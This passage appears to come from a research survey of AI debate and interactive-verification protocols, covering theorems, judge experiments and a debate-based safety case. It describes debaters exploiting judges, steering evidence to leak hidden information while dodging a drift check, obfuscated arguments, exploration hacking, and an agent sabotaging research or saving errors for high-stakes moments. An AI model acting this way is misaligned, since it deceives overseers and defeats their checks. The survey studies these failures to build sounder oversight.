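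The judge cannot use many fewer queries. Each bit read has two possible values, so a judge who reads ℓ bits can reach fewer than 2^ℓ positions across all possible debates. If the answer depends on all n input bits, the judge must be able to reach each of them, which takes at least log₂ n queries. A judge who uses randomness and errs with probability up to one third still needs at least log₂ n − 3 queries.

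The paper says that a million-bit input requires only about 20 queries, however complex the problem. That is the lower bound, and the construction may need more. If the judge's original calculation takes n² gates, the judge reads 43 bits. This is still very little, but a bit here is a symbol at a given location, and the theorem assumes the judge reads it perfectly. The paper leaves open how the number changes when the debaters have limited computing power or the judge must consult human values, and whether debates between real language models behave this way.

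### Experiments with human and model judges

Most experiments use a looser kind of debate, in which two models argue in ordinary language for a few rounds and the judge then chooses an answer based on the whole exchange. Researchers usually compare this with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the adviser in the 2023 study by Michael and colleagues was told to defend the correct answer in only half of the cases.

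In that study and a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Zhang and colleagues note that many of the human judges' mistakes in the 2023 consultancies happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues found that stronger advisers made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with these advisers more often, whether or not the advisers were right.

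Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate with weak model judges on mathematics, coding, logic and other tasks. When the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and did not consistently beat a judge that answered alone.

Comparing debate with consultancy can also overstate the benefit of debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that an adviser told to defend a wrong answer may do worse than one that can choose its answer. A fairer comparison is with open consultancy, in which the adviser argues for the answer it considers right.

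In 2025, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reported on human judges who assessed claims about COVID-19. Among judges with mainstream views, 8.6% switched from a correct judgment to a wrong one after a debate, compared with 22.9% after consultancy. Since a little under two thirds of each group had been right at the start, debate misled about 13% of those who were initially right, and consultancy about 36%. Consultancy also made more judges surer of answers that remained wrong.

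Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent study, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people across five experiments and wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. Each person chose a statement, read an exchange, and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides for three turns each, with at most 100 words per turn. In the consultancies, one copy defended an assigned side. By design, about half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

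| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41% | 58% | 0.028 |
| People, consultancy | 51% | 49% | 1.0 |
| People, debate, then a related question | 51% | 58% | 1.0 |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 46% | 65% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% | 0.068 |

People's accuracy rose after a debate but not after consultancy. However, the debate group started ten points lower, and guessing between the two options would have raised its accuracy to 50%. With about 100 people per experiment, a final accuracy of 58% is hard to distinguish from guessing. Carro and colleagues also write that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the p-value of 1.0 provides no statistical support for this.

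Model judges gained little from debate in most settings, and some became less accurate. Developers would like to use model judges because human judges are too slow and expensive for most training runs. Panels of model judges did not reliably help either. When the judges on a panel were similar, minority judges who were right switched to the wrong answer more often than minority judges who were wrong switched to the right one. In diverse panels, the pattern was reversed.

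Carro and colleagues also survey attempts to train models through debate. In a 2026 study, Wells and colleagues found that training with a weaker model as judge improved accuracy on mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In another, Kenton and colleagues found that debate training reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on another model's feedback. Reward hacking occurs when a model earns reward without doing what its developers intended.

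These results are average accuracies against particular debaters, so none of them measures a soundness error. They also provide little evidence about the theorems, because the judges weighed whole arguments instead of settling one narrow step.

### What a winning argument can convey besides the verdict

Debaters can usually reach the right verdict through several correct arguments. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, argue that a model can choose among these arguments to serve a purpose of its own. In their example, a model that has to show a bridge is unsafe can win with true evidence while choosing evidence that suggests neglected maintenance, a conclusion nobody asked it to support.

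A search problem makes the effect measurable. A program looks through a list at random until it finds a marked entry, and any marked entry is a correct answer. Depending on a hidden fact, either one quarter or three quarters of the marked entries are in the second half of the list. The answer's location is therefore evidence about the hidden fact, even though the program only searched at random. A program with access to the fact can strengthen this evidence by searching one half more often, and all its answers will still be correct.

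Holland and colleagues apply the idea to doubly-efficient debate. Alice, who knows a hidden yes-or-no fact, adds a small amount Δ to every probability she reports if the answer is yes and subtracts Δ if it is no. If Δ is below 1/(16d), an honest Bob has almost no chance of noticing, and Alice's probability of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the original computation outputs 1. But the change slightly biases the bits of the debate, and the information they reveal about the fact grows at least in proportion to Δ² times the number of steps, until the fact is largely exposed. The proof assumes that no step's outcome is close to certain.

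The leak is slow when K = 1. The limit on Δ is then 1/2400, so it takes on the order of six million steps to reveal much about a single yes-or-no fact. Long computations could have that many steps, and a model might have more effective ways to signal than the one in the proof.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues give Bob a second kind of challenge, in which he claims that Alice's reports have drifted in one direction over the last W steps. The judge then samples human answers for all of these steps and compares the average difference with a threshold that shrinks as 1/√W. Averaging makes a constant shift easier to detect because random errors tend to cancel over many steps. An honest Alice with a true claim still wins with probability at least 3/5, but an Alice who shifts her reports by 1/(d√W) or more wins with probability at most 1/150.

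The extra check greatly increases the human work. For K = 1, detecting a shift of 1/2400 takes a window of 256 steps. With the published constants, the judge needs about 44 million answers for each step, or about 11 billion in total. Smaller shifts need longer windows.

Alice could also avoid the check by alternating between upward and downward shifts in a pattern that an observer knows, which would keep the average near zero. The check does not apply to the bridge example either, because every statement there is accurate and the hint lies in the choice of evidence. Holland and colleagues claim only that their remedy limits the strategy they studied, not that it keeps hidden information out of a debate.

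## Debates that split a claim into smaller claims

In the dispute about counting primes, Bob wins because he knows which half of the range Alice has miscounted. In other disputes he may know that her argument is wrong, but not where. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can create this situation on purpose, by splitting an easy question into sub-claims so hard that neither side can find the false one. They called the result an obfuscated argument. Theorists have since designed two protocols that stop such arguments from winning, but both also reject some honest arguments.

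### A flaw that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that it is not prime, but the test reveals nothing about the factors, and finding them would take far too long. Suppose that Alice claims it is prime anyway. Any number that is not prime has a factor between 2 and its square root, so she picks a number X in that range and makes two claims:

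- There is no factor from 2 to X.
- There is no factor from X + 1 to the square root.

Bob knows that one of these is false. If he could reliably tell which, he could factor the number by answering the same question repeatedly. If he guesses, Alice splits the range he picked in the same way. Narrowing the range to a single number takes about a thousand rounds, and Bob has to guess right in every round, so his chance of winning is less than one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

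Alice can do this without a special number. To defend a false statement F, she picks a statement A that neither debater knows to be true or false, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". The second claim is false if A is true, and the first is false if A is false. Barnes and Christiano show how to split each claim again so that exactly one of the new claims is always false. After ten rounds there are 1024 claims, any one of which is almost certainly true.

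Researchers came across the problem of obfuscated arguments in debates between people about physics questions, such as how a ball on a string moves. As far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in these arguments.

The judge cannot reject every long argument, because honest ones can look the same as obfuscated ones. Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for two of the physics questions, and each had 20 to 30 claims before it was half finished. A dishonest Bob can reply that such an argument must contain a mistake somewhere, though he can't say where. If the judge accepts arguments in which nobody can find a flaw, obfuscated arguments win and the soundness error is large. If the judge rejects them, true claims with long arguments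 fail and the completeness error is large.

The original debate theorem avoids this dilemma by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can factor any number. Barnes and Christiano had extended the theorem from PSPACE to NEXP, a class of problems whose proofs can be exponentially long. For debaters limited to polynomial time, they now expect debate to reach only MA, the class of problems for which a prover can write out a whole proof and a randomized verifier can check it. If they are right, splitting claims gains nothing in general over writing out the whole proof.

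Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation by making Alice write out the full computation. However, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 forum post, explains that a version of the computation that people can judge may be far too long to write out, even when the model's own computation is short. The debaters can then explore only a small part of a long argument, so the method for splitting claims must be one that Alice cannot abuse.

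### Betting on the estimator's mistakes

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changes who has to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, still splits the claim, but Bob, the estimator, only estimates the probability that each sub-claim is true. Alice earns a reward by showing that his probabilities are wrong.

Before the debate, the parties agree on the number of rounds d, a rule for combining sub-claims into a verdict, and a number ρ that limits how sensitive this verdict may be to mistakes. The debate then runs as follows:

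1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability for yes. A trusted random draw turns his probability into a yes or a no, and Alice receives 1/ρ^(d+1) if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into q sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
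4. A second random draw picks one of these combinations, and the agreed rule turns it into a verdict of 1 or 0 on the current claim. The difference between this verdict and Bob's earlier probability, multiplied by the stake for the round, goes to Alice if she said "too low". If she said "too high", she receives minus this amount, and if she said "about right", nothing.
5. Alice chooses one sub-claim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that sub-claim and Bob's probability for it.
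6. After d rounds, a person judges the last sub-claim. Alice's reward follows the same formula, with the person's verdict in place of the random draw.

The stake is 1/ρ^d in the first round and grows by a factor of ρ each round, until it reaches 1 for the person's verdict. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

Suppose that Alice defends a false claim with ten sub-claims, all of which must be true, and that neither debater knows which one is false. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false, so he gives each a 90% probability of being true. This fits his earlier estimate that the main claim has no chance of being true, so Alice earns nothing from the comparison. She then has to choose a sub-claim and say whether Bob's probability for it is too low or too high. If she says "too low", she gains 0.1 with 90% probability and loses 0.9 with 10% probability, which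 averages zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero. Bob avoids losing to the obfuscated argument by reporting his uncertainty honestly.

If Alice knew which sub-claim was false, she could pick it, say "too high" and gain 0.9. A reader raised this case in a comment on the forum post announcing the protocol, and Irving replied that any result of this kind needs Bob to know what Alice knows. He suggested using the same or similar models for both and letting Bob see Alice's reasoning or context. If Alice is the stronger model, the result may not hold.

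### Why an honest prover needs a stable argument

A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has the wrong truth value with probability at most ε, the agreed rule gives the wrong verdict with probability at most ρε. This bound must hold however the sub-claims' errors depend on each other.

To see how this protects an honest Alice, take ρ = 4 and d = 3, and suppose Bob gives a true claim a probability of zero. Alice says "too low". If Bob then tells the truth about the sub-claims, the draw contradicts his earlier estimate and he loses the stake. He can delay this loss by choosing sub-claim probabilities that fit his lie, but stability then implies that at least one of them is wrong by at least a quarter. Alice picks the sub-claim with the largest error, and the stake quadruples.

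| Estimate that Alice challenges | Smallest error if Bob has kept up the lie | Stake | Bob's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim | 1 | 1/64 | 1/64 |
| Sub-claim from the first split | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/64 |
| Sub-claim from the second split | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/64 |
| Sub-claim from the third split, which a person judges | 1/64 | 1 | 1/64 |

Bob loses at least 1/64 on average wherever he stops lying, while his lie at the start deprives Alice of only 1/256. His best strategy is therefore to be honest, and Alice then earns 1/256. In general, an honest Alice earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average over the random draws, however much computing power Bob has. This completeness guarantee requires her to know the answer to every sub-claim and to have a stable way of splitting the claim.

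Without stability, Bob could hide a large error. If a conclusion needs all of 100 sub-claims to be true, he can reject it while giving each sub-claim only a 1% chance of being false. Alice then has no single large error to point to, even if she knows that every sub-claim is true.

### How the proof builds an estimator

Soundness does not depend on stability, or on anyone being able to answer the sub-claims. For every strategy that Alice might use, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that there is a Bob who limits her average reward to

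(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a margin that shrinks as Bob uses more computation. An Alice who lies about 30% of questions therefore earns at most 70% of the honest reward, plus η.

The average is over questions as well as random draws. On a particular question, a false answer may earn Alice more than a true one, and the outcome of a single debate is only weak evidence about who was right. The theorem therefore shows that frequent lying is a losing policy in training, but it does not bound the soundness error for any given claim.

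The proof constructs Bob by repeatedly correcting an estimator that initially assigns equal probability to every combination of true and false sub-claims. Corrections continue as long as some test, computable with a few calls to Alice, can tell Bob's random draws from the true answers by more than a small amount δ on average. Each correction shifts Bob's probabilities in the direction that the test indicates. A standard result about online gradient descent, a method of improving estimates step by step, limits the number of corrections to the order of 2^q/δ². When no such test remains, Alice can't gain more than a small margin from any choice of sub-claim or direction, because those choices are also tests of this kind.

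Nobody can run this procedure, since each correction uses the true answers, which may take exponential time to compute. The procedure shows that a suitable Bob exists and how large he needs to be, but developers would have to find him by training.

Bob's size is of the order of q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η², where n is the length of the question and each step may include a call to Alice. To be useful, η has to be smaller than the honest reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), so Bob's size grows with depth roughly as ρ^(2d). Exploring the whole argument would mean visiting q^d final sub-claims. By this bound, Bob can use less computation than that only if q is greater than ρ². For ρ = 4, that means at least 17 sub-claims per split, and the factor 2^(3q) is then already above 10¹⁵. A trained estimator might need far less computation, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

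The proof builds Bob's strategy from Alice's, so Alice has to commit to hers first. The result is called a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader picks the strategy that does best when the follower gives the best reply to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in every approximate equilibrium of this kind, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly. If she is wrong too often, she earns less than she would have by committing to an honest strategy.

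The guarantee holds only if Alice lacks the necessary knowledge on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, and if at most the same fraction have no stable argument. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, a guarantee of 95% accuracy allows each kind of failure on only one question in 25,600. For training, the paper recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that Alice always learns against something close to a best reply.

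The first version of the paper, from June 2025, had an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error and joined as authors, and the July 2026 revision explains what was wrong. In the definition of stability, the revision replaces conditional probabilities (the probability of a sub-claim given the answers to others) with marginal probabilities (the probability of each sub-claim by itself).

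In the original protocol, described in Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Bob could make each probability depend on the sub-claims before it, and the stakes grew by a chosen factor greater than 2. Bob now gives probabilities for whole combinations of sub-claims, the debate carries forward the marginal probability of the chosen sub-claim, and the stakes grow by a factor of ρ.

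### Choosing what to check by its influence

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presented a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, with a guarantee for every claim. Bob now looks at how Alice's conclusion depends on her sub-claims and picks one at random to check, without estimating anything.

In the paper's main example, Alice says that a statistical assumption is justified, and everyone agrees to accept this if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support the assumption. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them, or two thirds, meet this condition. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 papers meet it, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he finds a false sub-claim with probability at least 17/66, just over 1/4.

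If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single false sub-claim among the 50 would reverse the result. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure. The protocol instead lets him object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice then loses immediately.

Fractional block sensitivity extends this idea from majority votes to any rule for combining sub-claims. A sensitive block is a set of sub-claims whose truth values, if all of them were wrong together, would reverse the conclusion. Bob gives each sub-claim i a weight t_i of zero or more, so that

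the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1,

and makes the total of all the weights as small as possible. That smallest total is the fractional block sensitivity. In the example with 66 papers, every sensitive block contains at least 17 of them, so a weight of 1/17 for each is enough and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 papers, each paper is a sensitive block on its own, so each needs a weight of 1 and the total is 50. The revised paper on prover-estimator debate proves that a split is ρ-stable exactly when this number is at most ρ.

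The full protocol has d levels:

1. Alice splits the current claim and says which sub-claims are true. Her answers must lead to the conclusion she is defending.
2. Bob calculates the fractional block sensitivity. If it is above the agreed limit ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities in proportion to the weights, and Alice has to defend her answer about it in the same way.
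4. At the bottom level, a person judges the remaining sub-claim. Alice wins if her answer about it was right.

The proof of soundness is short. If Alice's conclusion is false but follows from her answers, then correcting her false answers would reverse it, so the false answers form a sensitive block. Their weights add up to at least 1, and all the weights add up to at most ρ, so Bob picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. The same reasoning applies at each further level, so after d levels the person sees a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

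For a sensitivity of 4 and a depth of 3, each run catches a lie with probability at least 1/64, so the soundness error of one run is at most 63/64. Bob makes new random choices each time, and the bound holds whatever happened in earlier runs, so a false claim has less than a 1% chance of surviving 293 runs. Each run needs one human judgment, so 293 judgments replace a check of all 99³ (970,299) sub-claims at the bottom of the argument. The number of runs still grows exponentially with depth, and ten levels would need almost five million runs.

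Honesty is a dominant strategy here, meaning that it is best for each debater whatever the other does. An honest Alice with a true claim and a suitable argument wins every run against any Bob. A Bob who follows the rules has the same minimum chance of exposing a false claim whatever Alice does, even if she has unlimited computing power. He doesn't have to know anything about the papers or adapt to Alice's strategy, and Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable than training for a Stackelberg equilibrium.

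The completeness guarantee assumes that people judge the final sub-claims without error. If they wrongly reject 1% of true sub-claims, independently each time, an honest Alice passes all 293 runs only about 5% of the time. The judge could allow a few losses, but would then need many more runs to tell an honest Alice from one who lies and is caught in one run out of 64.

### Why no protocol of this kind can do much better

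Li and colleagues also prove that their protocol is close to the best possible. Their lower bound applies even to a verifier that sees Alice's whole argument, has help from an honest Bob, and can choose each question to people based on earlier answers. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, such a verifier needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d questions at depth d to be right with probability 1 − ε. For a sensitivity of 4, a depth of 3 and an error of 1%, the minimum is 63 questions, and the protocol uses 293.

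The proof relies on there being many ways to flip the final conclusion by changing a few human answers. Choosing among these ways at random, with suitable probabilities, changes any particular answer with probability at most 1/ρ^d. A verifier that asks m questions therefore has at most an m/ρ^d chance of asking about a changed answer. If it doesn't ask about one, it gets the same answers it would have gotten had the conclusion been true.

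The proof treats human judgment as a black-box oracle and counts Bob's questions along with the judge's. A real Bob would be a model trained on extensive human writing and might predict many of the answers without asking. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could use Bob's knowledge, or Alice's limited computing power, to avoid the bound. They note that IP = PSPACE shows how much a verifier gains from seeing inside a computation, but they think it implausible that anyone could read human judgment like a program.

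The sensitivity limit resembles the robustness that single-prover protocols require. But in those protocols someone has to write down the whole computation in advance, whereas Alice can choose her sub-claims during the debate.

### Barnes's doubts

When the first version of prover-estimator debate appeared on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Barnes praised the formal work. But she wrote that it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split claims, and she called the paper's title "a bit misleading".

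Jacob Pfau of the UK's AI Security Institute asked Barnes why. He thought most people who knew about obfuscated arguments would learn something important from the result, unless they already understood that only completeness was at risk. He suggested she might instead doubt that the Bob in the proof was efficient enough to matter in practice. Barnes answered that she had always seen it as a completeness problem. A judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but the 2020 post had asked how to tell obfuscated arguments from similar-looking honest ones. She did not think the new protocol solved the examples in that post.

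Barnes's objection also applies to the protocol of Li and colleagues, because that protocol covers the same class of problems. An honest argument with 100 necessary steps has a sensitivity of 100, so Alice loses with it whenever the limit is below 100, even if she and Bob both know that every step is correct. But one of Barnes's criticisms is out of date. She read the original definition as ruling out any argument in which errors accumulate, whereas the corrected definition allows errors to grow by a factor of ρ at each level.

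How much this matters depends on how often people can find stable arguments for the things models know. Brown-Cohen and Irving reported in 2025 that such arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the final sub-claims, although they proved this for the original definition. Barnes thinks some honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with independent lines of evidence. Mathematical proofs usually depend on every step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking proofs in Lean and reserving debate for less exact claims.

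Pfau proposed measuring the problem with debates about whether a textbook's proof of a theorem uses a certain other theorem, judged by someone who can't see the proof. A dishonest debater could present a different but correct proof, so an honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural, and it is unclear what would count as independent evidence for that. Barnes wants experiments to use well-trained judges and to test whether debate gets the right answer very reliably, not just more often than some baseline.

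### From a theorem to a trained model

The theorems describe ideal strategies, but a developer has one trained model and needs to know whether it is safe to use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* sets out what else would have to be true to show that it is. Developers make a safety case when they set out, step by step and with evidence, why people can safely use a system in a particular setting. In this sketch, the system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It works for perhaps 12 hours at a time in a data centre with no outside connection and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

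The case rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the model close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. A model that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low while the model is in use.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

A debate theorem can show that good play is possible for models with limited computing power, which the first claim needs, but not that training will find it. Training may settle on a worse strategy, or the model may deliberately avoid strategies that would earn a high reward so that training never reinforces them (exploration hacking, in the sketch's terms). One idea for detecting exploration hacking is to estimate how much a trusted model improves when it can pick the best of many attempts, then check whether training yields at least that much improvement. Nobody yet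 knows how to rule out exploration hacking reliably.

For the second claim, the theorem shows that the debate gives nearly the same result as a much larger process, in which the debaters explore every argument and counterargument and people judge each one. Someone still has to show that this larger process would reach the truth. Some knowledge comes from experience with many examples and may have no step-by-step justification. According to the sketch, this is especially likely for judgments about what research is worth doing. Prover-estimator debate also has no check against Alice using a word in one sense in one sub-claim and another sense elsewhere, which can lead to a false conclusion even when each sub-claim looks right.

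People's mistakes are a further risk, especially consistent ones, which don't cancel out over many debates as random ones tend to. In the sketch, a model would also stand in for the human judge in training, and it could misrepresent what people would say, possibly on purpose.

The third claim relies on continued training. The developers keep using debates to evaluate the agent's answers and actions while it is in use, and they regularly update the model on the results, so its incentives stay the same. The fourth claim compares the error rate with the number of bad actions that sabotage would take. If the agent takes 2000 actions in a run and 1% of them are bad, sabotage has to require clearly more than about 20 bad actions. The sketch assumes that every error does as much harm as possible, because an agent that wants to cause harm might save its errors for the cases that matter most. The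 calculation fails if the agent can coordinate its errors across runs, so the developers reset the data centre.

Both of these claims fail where one or a few errors could be disastrous. Retraining after an error would come too late, and a model could behave well in training and misbehave only when such an opportunity arose. The sketch therefore covers only low-stakes uses, although these might include research on making later systems safe.

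According to the sketch, the argument "is not strong with current techniques". Its evidence for the second claim includes a proof about the debate protocol, and the first published proof for prover-estimator debate had an error that took about a year to correct. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes research on alignment safety cases more generally, because AI researchers have mostly used safety cases to justify systems they have already built, whereas engineers in industries such as aviation use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The debate sketch is a partial exception, because it determines how developers would train the model and keep training it while it is in use.

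## Questioning a model's answer one check at a time

Debate needs a second model to expose the first one's errors, and its theorems generally assume that the final human judgment is correct. Someone reviewing a single model's answer has no second model and may make mistakes. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a protocol for this situation. A person questions the model about details of its argument, and each check the model passes adds evidence until the total reaches a threshold. The guarantee holds against any cheating strategy, even with unlimited computing power, and allows for the person sometimes making mistakes in the checks.

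### The rules of the review

In the paper's main example, a model proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The organizer sees that Lee is both a keynote speaker and a panelist, and asks whether Lee can attend both sessions. The model must point to the two entries, and the organizer compares them with the records. If the keynote runs until 10:30 and the panel starts at 10:15, the claim fails.

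Before the review, the person chooses δ, the highest acceptable probability of accepting a false claim, and T, the largest number of rounds they can manage. Each check also needs two numbers:

- q is an upper bound on the probability that a false claim passes when the person carries out the check correctly.
- c is a lower bound on the probability that the person carries it out correctly.

The analysis assumes the worst about human mistakes, namely that a false claim passes whenever the person slips. A false claim therefore passes a check with probability at most

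p = 1 − c(1 − q).

The review then runs as follows:

1. The claim and the records it refers to stay fixed. The evidence value starts at 1, and the model presents its argument.
2. The person asks for a detail, the model supplies it, and the person carries out the check.
3. If the check passes, the person divides the evidence value by p. If it fails, they reject the claim immediately.
4. A question that only asks for clarification uses up a round but leaves the evidence value unchanged.
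5. The person accepts the claim as soon as the evidence value reaches 1/δ, and rejects it if T rounds go by first.

Suppose a false claim passes a correct check with probability 1/2 and the person errs 2% of the time. Then p is 0.51, so each pass nearly doubles the evidence. For a δ of 5%, the threshold is 20. The evidence reaches 14.8 after four passes and 29 after five, so the person accepts after the fifth.

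### Why the model cannot talk its way past the threshold

Zhang and colleagues prove two theorems. The first guarantees soundness. If the claim is false, the probability that the evidence value ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, however the model answers. The rounds need not be independent, but q and c must be valid bounds after every possible dialogue history.

The second theorem is about completeness and needs a third number, a, a lower bound on the probability that an honest model gives an adequate answer, one that is truthful and sufficient to pass the check. Let K be a number of rounds, no larger than T, within which a review without any errors always reaches the threshold. Then the person accepts a true claim with probability at least

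a₁c₁ · a₂c₂ · … · a_K c_K,

where the subscripts number the rounds. Soundness does not depend on a, so it holds even if nobody knows how honest or capable the model is.

The proof of soundness treats the evidence value as a gambler's money. The gambler starts with 1 and stakes everything on each check. A pass multiplies the money by 1/p, and a failure leaves nothing. If the claim is false, a pass has probability at most p, so a round does not increase the gambler's money on average. Statisticians call this money a test supermartingale. The model's answers may influence which question comes next, but they cannot make the game favourable to the gambler, because the bound on a pass holds whatever happened in earlier rounds.

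The person may also decide after each check whether to go on. To see why this is safe, suppose the gambler plans to stop on reaching 20. The average amount when the gambler stops cannot exceed the initial 1, and the money is never negative, so the gambler reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20. This is Ville's inequality, which *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces to work by Jean Ville in 1939. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that the underlying theorem needs no restriction on when the gambler stops, because the money cannot fall below zero. An ordinary statistical test with a sample size chosen in advance loses its guarantee if the tester keeps checking the results and stops when they look favorable.

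If all the checks are equally strong, multiplication gives the same result, since a false claim passes five checks with probability at most 0.51⁵. The gambling argument also covers reviews in which the person chooses stronger or weaker checks as the dialogue develops, so the number needed isn't known in advance.

The odds that a claim is true depend on both the evidence value and how often the model's claims are true in general, so an evidence value of 29 does not mean the odds are 29 to 1. The guarantee covers a single review of a fixed claim, so a model that revises a rejected answer and resubmits it gets another chance to deceive the person.

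### How long a review should be

The table shows how both bounds fall as the number of checks grows. It continues the example with p = 0.51 and assumes that an honest model always answers adequately.

| Checks required | Evidence value after passing | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 51% | 98% |
| 4 | 14.8 | 6.8% | 92% |
| 5 | 29 | 3.5% | 90% |
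| 7 | 111 | 0.9% | 87% |
| 10 | 840 | 0.12% | 82% |

If an honest model's answers are adequate only 99% of the time, the true claim's chance of passing five checks falls from 90% to 86%.

Zhang and colleagues use the term "effective region" for the review lengths that meet both error targets. If the targets are to accept at most 5% of false claims and reject at most 15% of true ones, any length from five to eight checks works. No length meets targets of 1% and 10%, because the first requires at least seven checks and the second allows at most five. Better tools might help, though a longer review would not. If the person carried out 99.5% of checks correctly, seven checks would meet both targets.

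Several small checks can also be safer than one exact but demanding check. In the paper's example, a person must confirm the product of two 20×20 matrices. Zhang and colleagues assume the person would do the full multiplication correctly 93.8% of the time, so a wrong product could pass up to 6.2% of the time. Five Freivalds checks with the same total effort reduce this to 3.3%, and a correct product passes at least 91% of the time.

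However, this comparison depends on assumed numbers. If the mental load of the full multiplication were half as great, a wrong product would pass at most 3.4% of the time and a correct one at least 96.6% of the time. The full multiplication would then be about as safe as the five small checks and would reject fewer correct products.

### Where the bounds come from

The theorems take q and c as given, so their guarantees depend on those values being right. For Freivalds' check, algebra shows that q is 1/2 whatever the prover does. A proof assistant can also provide a bound. For many other claims, the person can write a complete list of requirements and draw from it at random.

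The conference schedule shows how weak such a list can be. Ten sessions give 100 requirements: one on availability for each session, and two for each of the 45 pairs, covering shared rooms and shared speakers. A schedule with a single conflict may violate only one requirement, so a random draw misses it with probability 99%. If the organizer carries out 90% of checks correctly, reaching a δ of 5% takes 332 passed checks, and the organizer's errors would almost always cause a correct schedule to fail at least one of them. Checking every requirement once would take only 100 checks. Random draws save work only if a false claim must fail a large share of the possible checks, much as the single-prover protocols for human judgment need a robust computation.

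A person will also want to ask follow-up questions about suspicious answers, but the bound for random questions does not cover these. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the person ask a random question in each round with a probability chosen beforehand, and otherwise ask whatever they like, without telling the model which kind it is. The proof assumes that the free questions never reveal an error. If half of the questions in a review by Freivalds' check are random, q rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the example above needs 11 passed checks instead of five.

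The bound on human reliability is harder to justify. It has to hold after every dialogue, including one in which the model answers accurately but in a way that makes the check confusing. An average success rate is not enough. Suppose 98 reviewers in 100 always check correctly and the other two let everything pass. The average is 98%, but a false claim has a 2% chance of reaching one of those two, and it will then pass any number of checks. The table's figure of 0.12% for ten checks would be far too low.

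Nobody has measured these human error rates for the protocol. Zhang and colleagues ran no experiments with people, but they cite a 2020 study by Saunders and colleagues that gives some reason for doubt. Each judge in that study saw only one step of an argument. The judges found some faulty arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and combining the verdicts did not give a reliable result.

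For many questions, no bound on false passes is available. Zhang and colleagues exclude matters of taste, contested judgments, claims whose evidence is missing, and claims about how a program behaves on every possible input. Questioning a model may still help a person understand such a claim, but the passed checks do not provide a guarantee. Checking that a quotation matches its source also does not show whether the source is right.

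Two other recent methods also accumulate evidence by betting, but they compute it from a model's scores. Sadhuka and colleagues' method monitors AI agents while they work, and Cho and Sun's determines when an AI system should release an answer it has been revising. Both calibrate the scores on earlier examples, so their guarantees depend on how closely those examples resemble later cases. A bound derived from the structure of the task doesn't require calibration examples.

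### When a second model asks the questions

In May 2026, the same three researchers introduced Prover-Verifier Deliberation in *Trust but Verify*. It keeps the dialogue but drops the bounds. One language model answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five sub-claims. A second model accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the sub-claim it finds weakest. The first model may then defend its answer or change it. The system treats an answer as reliable if the second model accepts it and the first never changed it.

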